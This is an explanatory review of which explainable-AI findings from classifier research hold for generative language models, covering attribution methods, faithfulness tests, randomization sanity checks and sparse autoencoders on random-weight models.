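# Which findings from explainable-AI research hold for generative language models

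## What did explainable-AI research test, and what changes when the model writes text?

Explainable-AI research looks for ways to show people why a model produced a particular output. This is hard to see in a neural network because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, that nobody can interpret directly. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers tested the field's methods, and many did badly. Some explanations hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights with random numbers. Others changed while the model's answer stayed the same, or made no difference to the people who read them. Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers, mostly of images and short texts. Many of the models people now use write text instead, so whether the older findings apply to them has to be judged one finding at a time.

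A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. For a film review, it might score "positive" and "negative" and choose the label with the higher score. That score is then the obvious thing to explain. Language models instead estimate how probable a word is given the words around it (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models*). A chat assistant does this one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The first stage of training, on very large amounts of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training to follow requests, often with human feedback on the answers, produces an instruction-tuned model.

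### Six ways to assign credit

An attribution method gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to an output. A saliency map displays those scores over the input, as a heat map on a photograph or as highlighted words. In the formulas below, x is the input, xᵢ is its i-th part (a pixel or a word), f(x) is the output score being explained, and φᵢ is the attribution score for part i.

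The cheapest method is the gradient, which measures how fast the score would move if one part changed very slightly:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the part's own value, as one would multiply a coefficient by its variable in a linear model:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

A language model takes in each token as a long vector of numbers, called its embedding, so the product above becomes a dot product. Researchers using the plain gradient take the size of the gradient vector.

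Slopes mislead wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single variable whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only variable there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for missing information (a black image, or an embedding of zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the slopes along the way:

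φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property that goes by the name of completeness.

The remaining methods need no slopes, because they take parts of the input away and watch the score. Occlusion, also known as erasure, removes one part at a time and records the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes many random combinations of parts and fits a simple linear model g to the results. The fit minimizes

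Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes explanations with too many parts.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. If the words of a sentence arrived one by one in random order, a word's Shapley value would be the average change in the score at the moment of its arrival:

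φᵢ = Σ [s!(d − s − 1)!/d!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

Here v(S) is the score when only the words in the set S are present, s is the number of words in S, d is the total number of words, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain word i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and several other methods share one form, a constant plus one score for each part present. Within that family, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the output, missing parts score zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more.

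### The phrase "not bad"

A sentiment classifier might give a score of 0 when neither word is present, −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone, and +1 for "not bad". Occlusion removes one word and measures how far the score falls. Removing "not" lowers the score from 1 to −3, so "not" gets 4. Removing "bad" lowers it from 1 to −1, so "bad" gets 2. Shapley values average a word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Not" changes the score by −1 if it is added first and by +4 if it is added second, which averages to 1.5. "Bad" changes it by −3 or +2, which averages to −0.5. So "bad" counts toward the positive score under occlusion but against it under Shapley values.

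Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion measures how much the model's score for the full phrase drops when a word is removed. Shapley values divide the whole rise from 0 to 1 between the words, so they add up to 1, whereas the occlusion scores add up to 6. Other methods can match either set of results. Let a and b run from 0 to 1 as "not" and "bad" fade in. The expression −a − 3b + 5ab then reproduces the model's score for all four versions of the phrase. Its gradient at the full phrase is 4 and 2, the same as occlusion, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients from the empty phrase give 1.5 and −0.5, the same as Shapley values. LIME with no penalty and equal weight on the four versions also gives 1.5 and −0.5, but its scores move to 4 and 2 as the weight on the empty version shrinks towards zero, so the sign of the score for "bad" depends on how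 the software is set to weight the versions.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give the first number all the credit, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call a preference for one result "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline can also change the result. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show that for the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients split the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) but give all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0). They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices. A disagreement between two saliency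 maps therefore doesn't prove that either is wrong, and finding the wrong ones takes a separate test.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Such a test needs a standard, and people easily confuse two, faithfulness and plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it has legal consequences.

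Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this map because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached them. People's ratings of an explanation are not evidence of faithfulness either, because somebody who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparing an explanation with the words that humans have marked as the correct evidence, because those marks show what the model should have used.

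Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, every test of faithfulness relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature up to 2020. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The third underlies the deletion test, which removes the parts an explanation marks as important and measures how much the output changes. "Not bad" violates it, because "bad" contributes −3 without "not" and +2 with it. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and they expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes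 or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different measures rest on different assumptions and conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Choosing what to explain

When a model writes text there is no single f(x). The probability of an answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is a product,

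p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

and any factor, or the whole product, could serve as the target. Each generated token also appears twice, first as an output and then as part of the input for the next step.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates the difficulty with a translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" help to predict it, so they deserve credit in an explanation of why that token came next. But if the explanation is meant to show which part of the prompt accounts for "noir", the credit should go to "black". Nguyen also applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, on 120 factual questions in a chat format with answers of at most 16 tokens. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total credit, the question 25%, the system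 prompt 10%, and formatting tokens 36%.

Reading such a map as an account of the prompt's influence is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Someone investigating an invented fact in a summary might see most of the credit on the summary's own earlier words and conclude that the source document had no part in the error, although the map doesn't measure that. When Nguyen kept the earlier output fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Rankings based on the token's raw score (its logit) also differed from those based on the logarithm of its probability, with a correlation of just 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order.

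Completeness, the requirement that the scores sum to a specified total, did not hold either. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection changes abruptly as the input moves away from the baseline. With 200 steps along the path, the scores missed the total by a median of 47%; holding the selection fixed reduced the gap to 17%. The token ranking still beat random rankings in a deletion test on 91% of targets, so a method can be useful even when its mathematical guarantee fails. These results come from one attribution method on short answers, and the exact percentages would surely differ for an essay.

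One solution is to explain the whole answer at once. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses as the single number to attribute. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also explains whole answers, in its case answers based on documents. It removes random sets of sentences from the documents, records how probable the original answer remains, and fits a linear model much as LIME does. In one example, 32 such trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences. A user can also select a single statement, and the method then explains the probability of that statement given the answer so far. The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The scores measure what led the model to write a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes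 something false as a result, that sentence should score highly.

Another common practice is to score each answer token against the prompt and add up the results. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that every generation step is a classification over the vocabulary, so the old methods apply to each step. But adding the scores loses the influence that passes through earlier output. Suppose a model computes a subtotal from a number in the prompt and then writes its final answer. If 0.8 of the influence on the final token comes from the subtotal and 0.2 from the wording of the question, and all the influence on the subtotal comes from the number, the direct prompt scores for the final token include only the wording. Walker and Ewetz multiply the shares along each path, which gives the number 0.8. If the matrix A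 holds the direct shares, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, or A(I − A)⁻¹.

They report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40% on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. However, the shares can't be negative and must sum to 1, so the procedure sets every negative score to zero. The Shapley values for "not bad", 1.5 and −0.5, would become 1 and 0, and the map would no longer show the evidence against the output.

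A third possible target is a contrast between two tokens. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and one choice has to satisfy grammar, tense and meaning together. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore explain why the model produced a target token instead of a chosen alternative, the foil. They replace the target's score q(target) by a difference, so that the gradient becomes

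φᵢ = ∂[q(target) − q(foil)]/∂xᵢ

Contrastive occlusion scores each input word by how much removing it lowers the probability of the target (the predicted word), minus how much it lowers the probability of the foil (the alternative it is compared with). For example, after "Can you stop the dog from", the model predicts "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the most weight to the word just before the prediction, "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing" ending. The most important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

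Yin and Neubig tested this on two base models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Contrastive scores identified the word that determines the correct grammar better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, that is evidence of plausibility, because grammar rules show which word a model should attend to, not which word it did attend to. A study with ten graduate students in machine learning found a modest benefit. Their guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The approach suits a choice between two words, but an answer of several paragraphs usually has no obvious foil.

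### Text with words missing

Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and the deletion test all run the model on text with parts removed or replaced. The altered text may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about images. Removing pixels might lower a score simply because the network was never trained on images like the altered one.

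Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often erasing words from a sentence puts it out of distribution for a language model. They tested two versions of the small model Gemma-2b: one they had fine-tuned to label the sentiment of film reviews, and the released instruction-tuned version. They erased between 10% and 50% of the words in each sentence, starting with those that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted the result as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of intact sentences. This happened in 0.3% to 2.3% of cases for the fine-tuned version, depending on the attribution method, and in 20% to 81% for the instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning on one narrow task seems to make a model largely insensitive to broken sentences, which would mean that tests on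 classifiers understated the problem. In an instruction-tuned model, a drop in the score after a word is erased may reflect the broken sentence as much as the importance of the word.

### Explanations in words

Unlike an image classifier, a chat assistant can comment on its own output, and many users will take that comment as the explanation. A self-explanation is a model's account, in words, of why it gave an answer. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, and readers often treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

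Jacovi and Goldberg discussed an earlier approach, in which developers add a separate text generator to a classifier and train the generator on human-written explanations. This training rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. In a chat assistant, the same model writes both the answer and the reasons, token by token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that even then, an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive but miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output. Written reasons also contain no scores to rank, so the tests for saliency maps do not apply to them without changes.

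### The findings and the verdicts

The table lists the earlier findings about classifiers that may not hold for generative models. Attention weights, in the fourth row, are numbers inside a model that set how much each word influences the model's processing of every other word.

| Classic finding | Kind of test behind it |
|---|---|
| Some saliency maps barely depend on what the model has learned | Give an image classifier random weights and compare the maps |
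| A drop in the score after a deletion may come from the strangeness of the damaged input | Delete the top-ranked pixels, retrain the classifier on the damaged images and measure again |
| An explanation can change while the answer stays the same | Alter an image in a way that leaves the prediction intact |
| Attention weights need not show which words mattered | Look for different attention weights that leave a text classifier's output the same |
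| Convincing reasons in words need not be the model's reasons | Compare the written reasons with the classifier's behaviour |
| Many explanations add little to simulatability, an observer's ability to predict the model's output | Ask people to predict a classifier's output with and without explanations |
| Explanations can increase over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong answers | Let people decide with a classifier's advice, with and without explanations |
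| Explanations can miss a hidden fault | Train an image classifier to use a misleading cue and check whether explanations expose it |

Each finding receives one of four verdicts. It holds if a comparable test on a generative language model gave the same result. It holds in a changed form if the problem reappeared with a different cause or size, or under new conditions. It fails if a comparable test gave the opposite result. Otherwise it is untested, even if the old result seems likely to carry over.

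Two tests are comparable if they measure the same thing against the same kind of control. Running an attribution method on a chat assistant and finding the highlights sensible does not meet this standard. The type of model also matters, because results from base models and classifiers may not transfer to the instruction-tuned models that people use. A language model fine-tuned to output one of two sentiment labels, such as one version of Gemma-2b, counts as a classifier. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b counts as a generative model even when it labels the same reviews, though its one-word answers are weak evidence about longer answers.

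## Do explanation methods still give convincing results on a network with random weights?

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is gone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In their parameter randomization test, they computed saliency maps for a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers, computed the maps again and measured how similar the two sets were. A map that stays the same is useless for debugging, because it would look the same even if the model had different faults.

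### Randomizing an image classifier

Besides the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the experiment covered several methods popular for image networks. Most of these networks are convolutional: they slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, a feature map, that records where its pattern occurs. GradCAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score S with respect to it, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

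map = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over the grid

GradCAM produces a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation gives finer detail. It computes the gradient from the output back to the pixels, but sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, a common unit that lets positive numbers through and outputs zero for negative ones. Guided GradCAM multiplies these two maps together. SmoothGrad averages a method's maps over many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

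Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In cascading randomization, they randomized the layers one after another, from the output towards the input, until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, to see which layers a saliency map depended on.

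They compared the maps with several measures. Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. They computed it once on the signed scores and once on the absolute values, where −5 counts as much as +5. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their average values, variation and shared pattern. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

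Gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed on any network, even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. In their maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception had been randomized, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with those in the original map. But the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Which pixels counted for or against "junco" was now a matter of chance, and someone judging the maps by eye would have missed this change.

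Adebayo and colleagues then shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorizing, and on new images these networks did no better than chance. If an explanation of a CT-scan classifier stays the same when the classifier is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. The explanations from gradients, SmoothGrad and GradCAM changed in this test too. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed, but the digit remained easy to see.

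### Why a random network can draw a bird

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps and found that the closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A viewer can easily mistake such a picture for an explanation, because one would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

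They worked out how this can happen in a very small network, with one 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In an even area such as a clear sky, the on-off pattern is the same everywhere, and so is the gradient. At an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it. None of this requires trained weights.

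Methods that multiply by the input have a simpler problem, because the input can stay visible in the explanation even when the network's weights are random. A picture usually stays recognizable after its pixels are multiplied by random numbers, especially if most of it is black, since black pixels are zero and stay zero. Integrated gradients include such an input factor, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which doesn't depend on the model.

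### Objections to the test

A saliency map that stays the same when a network's weights are randomized may still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and then a good method should highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. To separate the method from the task, they built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on something that a random one would not single out. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and on the trained network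 it highlighted only the espresso. On these tasks it did as well as the plain gradient.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different fault, in the measurement. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If a method returns pure noise, σ_AB is about zero, the second factor nearly vanishes, and the two maps count as very different. So a method that ignores the model completely can get an excellent score. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage in this test over smoother methods. In occlusion tests the order reversed, and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

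They also showed that a faithful map should often change only in part. In cascading randomization, the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the procedure. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the grass should have a low score before and after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. In ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomizing a layer still correlated significantly. The model had changed only somewhat, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

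Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. This narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more disordered the scores become once all the weights are random:

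q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)]/ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map of the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad in this ranking, and no method was best throughout. Even with this version, methods such as GradCAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below random scores, though by small margins.

The ranking of methods in the 2018 experiment has therefore not held up well, and whether Guided Backpropagation fails depends on the task and the measure. Hedström and colleagues observed at least some change in every method they tested. The principle behind the test, that a method independent of the model cannot explain it, has held up better. Yona and Greenfeld accept it, though they suspect that it is too weak a requirement to separate the methods people use. Sarpong and Commey treat both of the 2018 checks as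 necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for a user's task. The warning about judging maps by eye also stands, because it rests on the difference between the signed and unsigned scores of integrated gradients, which none of the critics dispute.

### From pictures to text

Text has no edges, so the most striking cause of the problem is absent. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated both tests on BERT, an earlier language model, fine-tuned to label the sentiment of film reviews. On images, the outline of the input persisted in integrated gradients until they removed the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), but on text the scores changed with or without that factor. The typical similarity to the original scores dropped to about zero as soon as they randomized the top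 layer. Their explanation is that a token's score is a sum over all the dimensions of its embedding, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the input leaves no visible pattern.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got a less reassuring result from four BERT-type classifiers on four datasets. They randomized only the layers on top of the pretrained network, took the top-ranked quarter of the tokens before and after, and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Two random quarters of a long text would score about 14%. The average was 69% for the gradient, 64% for SmoothGrad, 50% for integrated gradients and 29% for an approximation of Shapley values. They also compared pairs of trained classifiers that differed only in the random initial weights of their top layers. The averages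 for the same four methods, in the same order, were 68%, 67%, 56% and 65%. The gradient's top-ranked tokens therefore overlapped about as much between a trained classifier and one with randomized top layers as between two trained classifiers.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared signed scores, whereas Zafar and colleagues used the length of each token's score vector, which has no sign. If a random top layer happens to reverse the roles of "positive" and "negative", every signed score flips, but the same words keep the largest scores in magnitude. Over several random draws, the typical similarity between signed scores would then be near zero while the ranking by magnitude hardly changed, much as with integrated gradients on the junco. Some overlap is also appropriate, by Binder and colleagues' argument, because the pretrained part of the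 network was not randomized.

In a deletion test by Zafar and colleagues, every explanation method beat random rankings even on untrained classifiers. On one set of film reviews, removing words in the order given by the Shapley-based ranking changed the prediction after about half as many deletions as removing them in random order. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure too, which seems too harsh, because an untrained classifier still computes something from its input and a faithful ranking should find the words that affect its output. But the result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that the explanation reflects anything learned.

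### Untested on chat assistants

All of these models were classifiers. No published study seems to have run either randomization test on the token attributions of an instruction-tuned model, so the findings remain untested on such models.

Recent attribution methods are supported by evidence other than random-weight tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) evaluates its method on several instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One test replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros. Another replaces all the other embeddings instead, which should leave the correct next token probable. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also evaluates its method partly by altering the input, and reports better scores than integrated gradients, ContextCite and other methods on models including Phi-3 and Llama-3.1. These results suggest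 that the rankings reflect which tokens affect the model's output, but they don't show how much of a ranking an untrained model would also produce.

A rerun on a language model would be harder than on an image classifier, because a random classifier still produces a score for "junco", while a random language model produces no answer worth explaining. For its benchmark, *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) used a copy of Llama-3-70B with random weights as a baseline for guessing, and found that it could not even guess. An experimenter could get round this by keeping the trained model's answer and explaining the probability that the random copy gives to the same words. Some similarity between the trained and random models' explanation maps would be no cause for alarm, because transformers, the usual design for language models, have skip connections throughout that carry information about each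 token past the random layers.

Such a rerun could also help explain why formatting tokens received so much credit in Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE. If they received a similar share in a randomized copy of the model, the likely cause would be the architecture or the tokens' positions rather than anything the model had learned about chat formats.

Shuffling the labels is harder to adapt to language models, because most of their training text has no labels. The closest equivalent is the answer in an instruction-tuning example. One could pair each request with the answer to a different request, fine-tune a base model until it had memorized these pairs, and fine-tune a second copy on the correct pairs. Both copies can assign a probability to the same answer to the same request, so their maps can be compared. If the maps agreed, they would not reflect what the model had learned about which answers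 suit which requests. The result would be less clear than with images, because a base model already connects questions with answers before fine-tuning, so part of the map should stay the same. Fine-tuning on film reviews randomly labeled "positive" or "negative" would give a result that is easier to interpret, but the model would then be doing little more than classification.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

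Researchers have compared trained and random language models for a different kind of explanation, which describes the model's internal activations. As a transformer processes text, each token has a vector of numbers that every layer uses and adds to. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction, with many more concepts than the vector has numbers and only a few active at a time.

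A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z + c

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|, which favors accurate copies of x and few active entries in z; some designs instead fix the number of active entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. There are often tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a description, such as "legal terminology". A language model also uses the description to predict where the feature is active, and how well it predicts this is the feature's automatic interpretability score.

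Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia base models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's original weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was similar but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise by giving each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

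The study scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the activations of both versions with similar accuracy. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The features themselves did differ. For each feature, Heap and colleagues measured how its activation spread over the vocabulary, using the entropy

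H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, because most features responded to one token or a handful. Such features are very easy to describe, which may be why they score well.

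Part of the reason may be that random weights preserve the structure of the input. If x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients z but new directions. A feature for a particular word can therefore survive a random layer. Heap and colleagues tested this in toy models and found signs that random networks may even make their inputs sparser, but they do not claim to know whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in Pythia. They also note that the autoencoder may be describing the random network correctly.

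For base models, the 2018 finding holds in a changed form. Saliency maps from trained and random networks were hard to tell apart, whereas the explanations of trained and random Pythia models differed, but the usual scores did not reflect the difference. This evidence comes from one model family, with one language model writing the descriptions, and the result has not been tested on instruction-tuned models.

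Other comparisons did separate random models from trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose automatic interpretability scores clearly distinguished trained from random transformers with a single layer. This fits the wider gap in the smallest Pythia models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who studied transformers trained on chess games and found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from them than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because a rare word often expresses a rare concept. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is a useful concept in chess, but it need not be rare, and it can't be identified from any single move in the record. If this is right, comparing against random weights is most informative for features that can't be identified from single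 tokens.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, they froze the decoder at random values, so the features had random directions. In another, they did the same to the encoder, so chance largely determined when each feature was active. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

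In the main result, the restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), which measures how well a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment. They scored slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). An edit in this test might transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and it succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

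These figures seem to come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a direction at right angles to r. Training determines u, which can vary widely in a space with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B. However, Korznikov and colleagues use the same threshold of 0.8 elsewhere to decide whether an autoencoder has found a true feature, so by their own standard a soft-frozen direction still counts as the random one it started from.

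The stricter versions did worse on causal editing, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 with a fully frozen decoder and 0.63 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. In one design, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder could reproduce also fell, from 0.85 to about 0.6. The interpretability scores need careful interpretation because they depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

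This comparison undermines sparse probing more than any other measure. Autoencoders with a frozen decoder matched fully trained ones at 0.70 in one setting, and those with a frozen encoder reached 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. The autoencoders for Gemma had 73,728 features, and the test picks the best one for each concept. With that many features, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each data point. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as happens in real models, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which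 keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none. Reproducing activations well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, though not all designs failed as badly.

### Testing a finding against a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers test every interpretability finding against a null model, a system known to lack what they are looking for. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

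The proposed procedure is short. The researcher applies the method to the real model and records a score T, then applies it to B null models and counts how many score at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T)/(B + 1)

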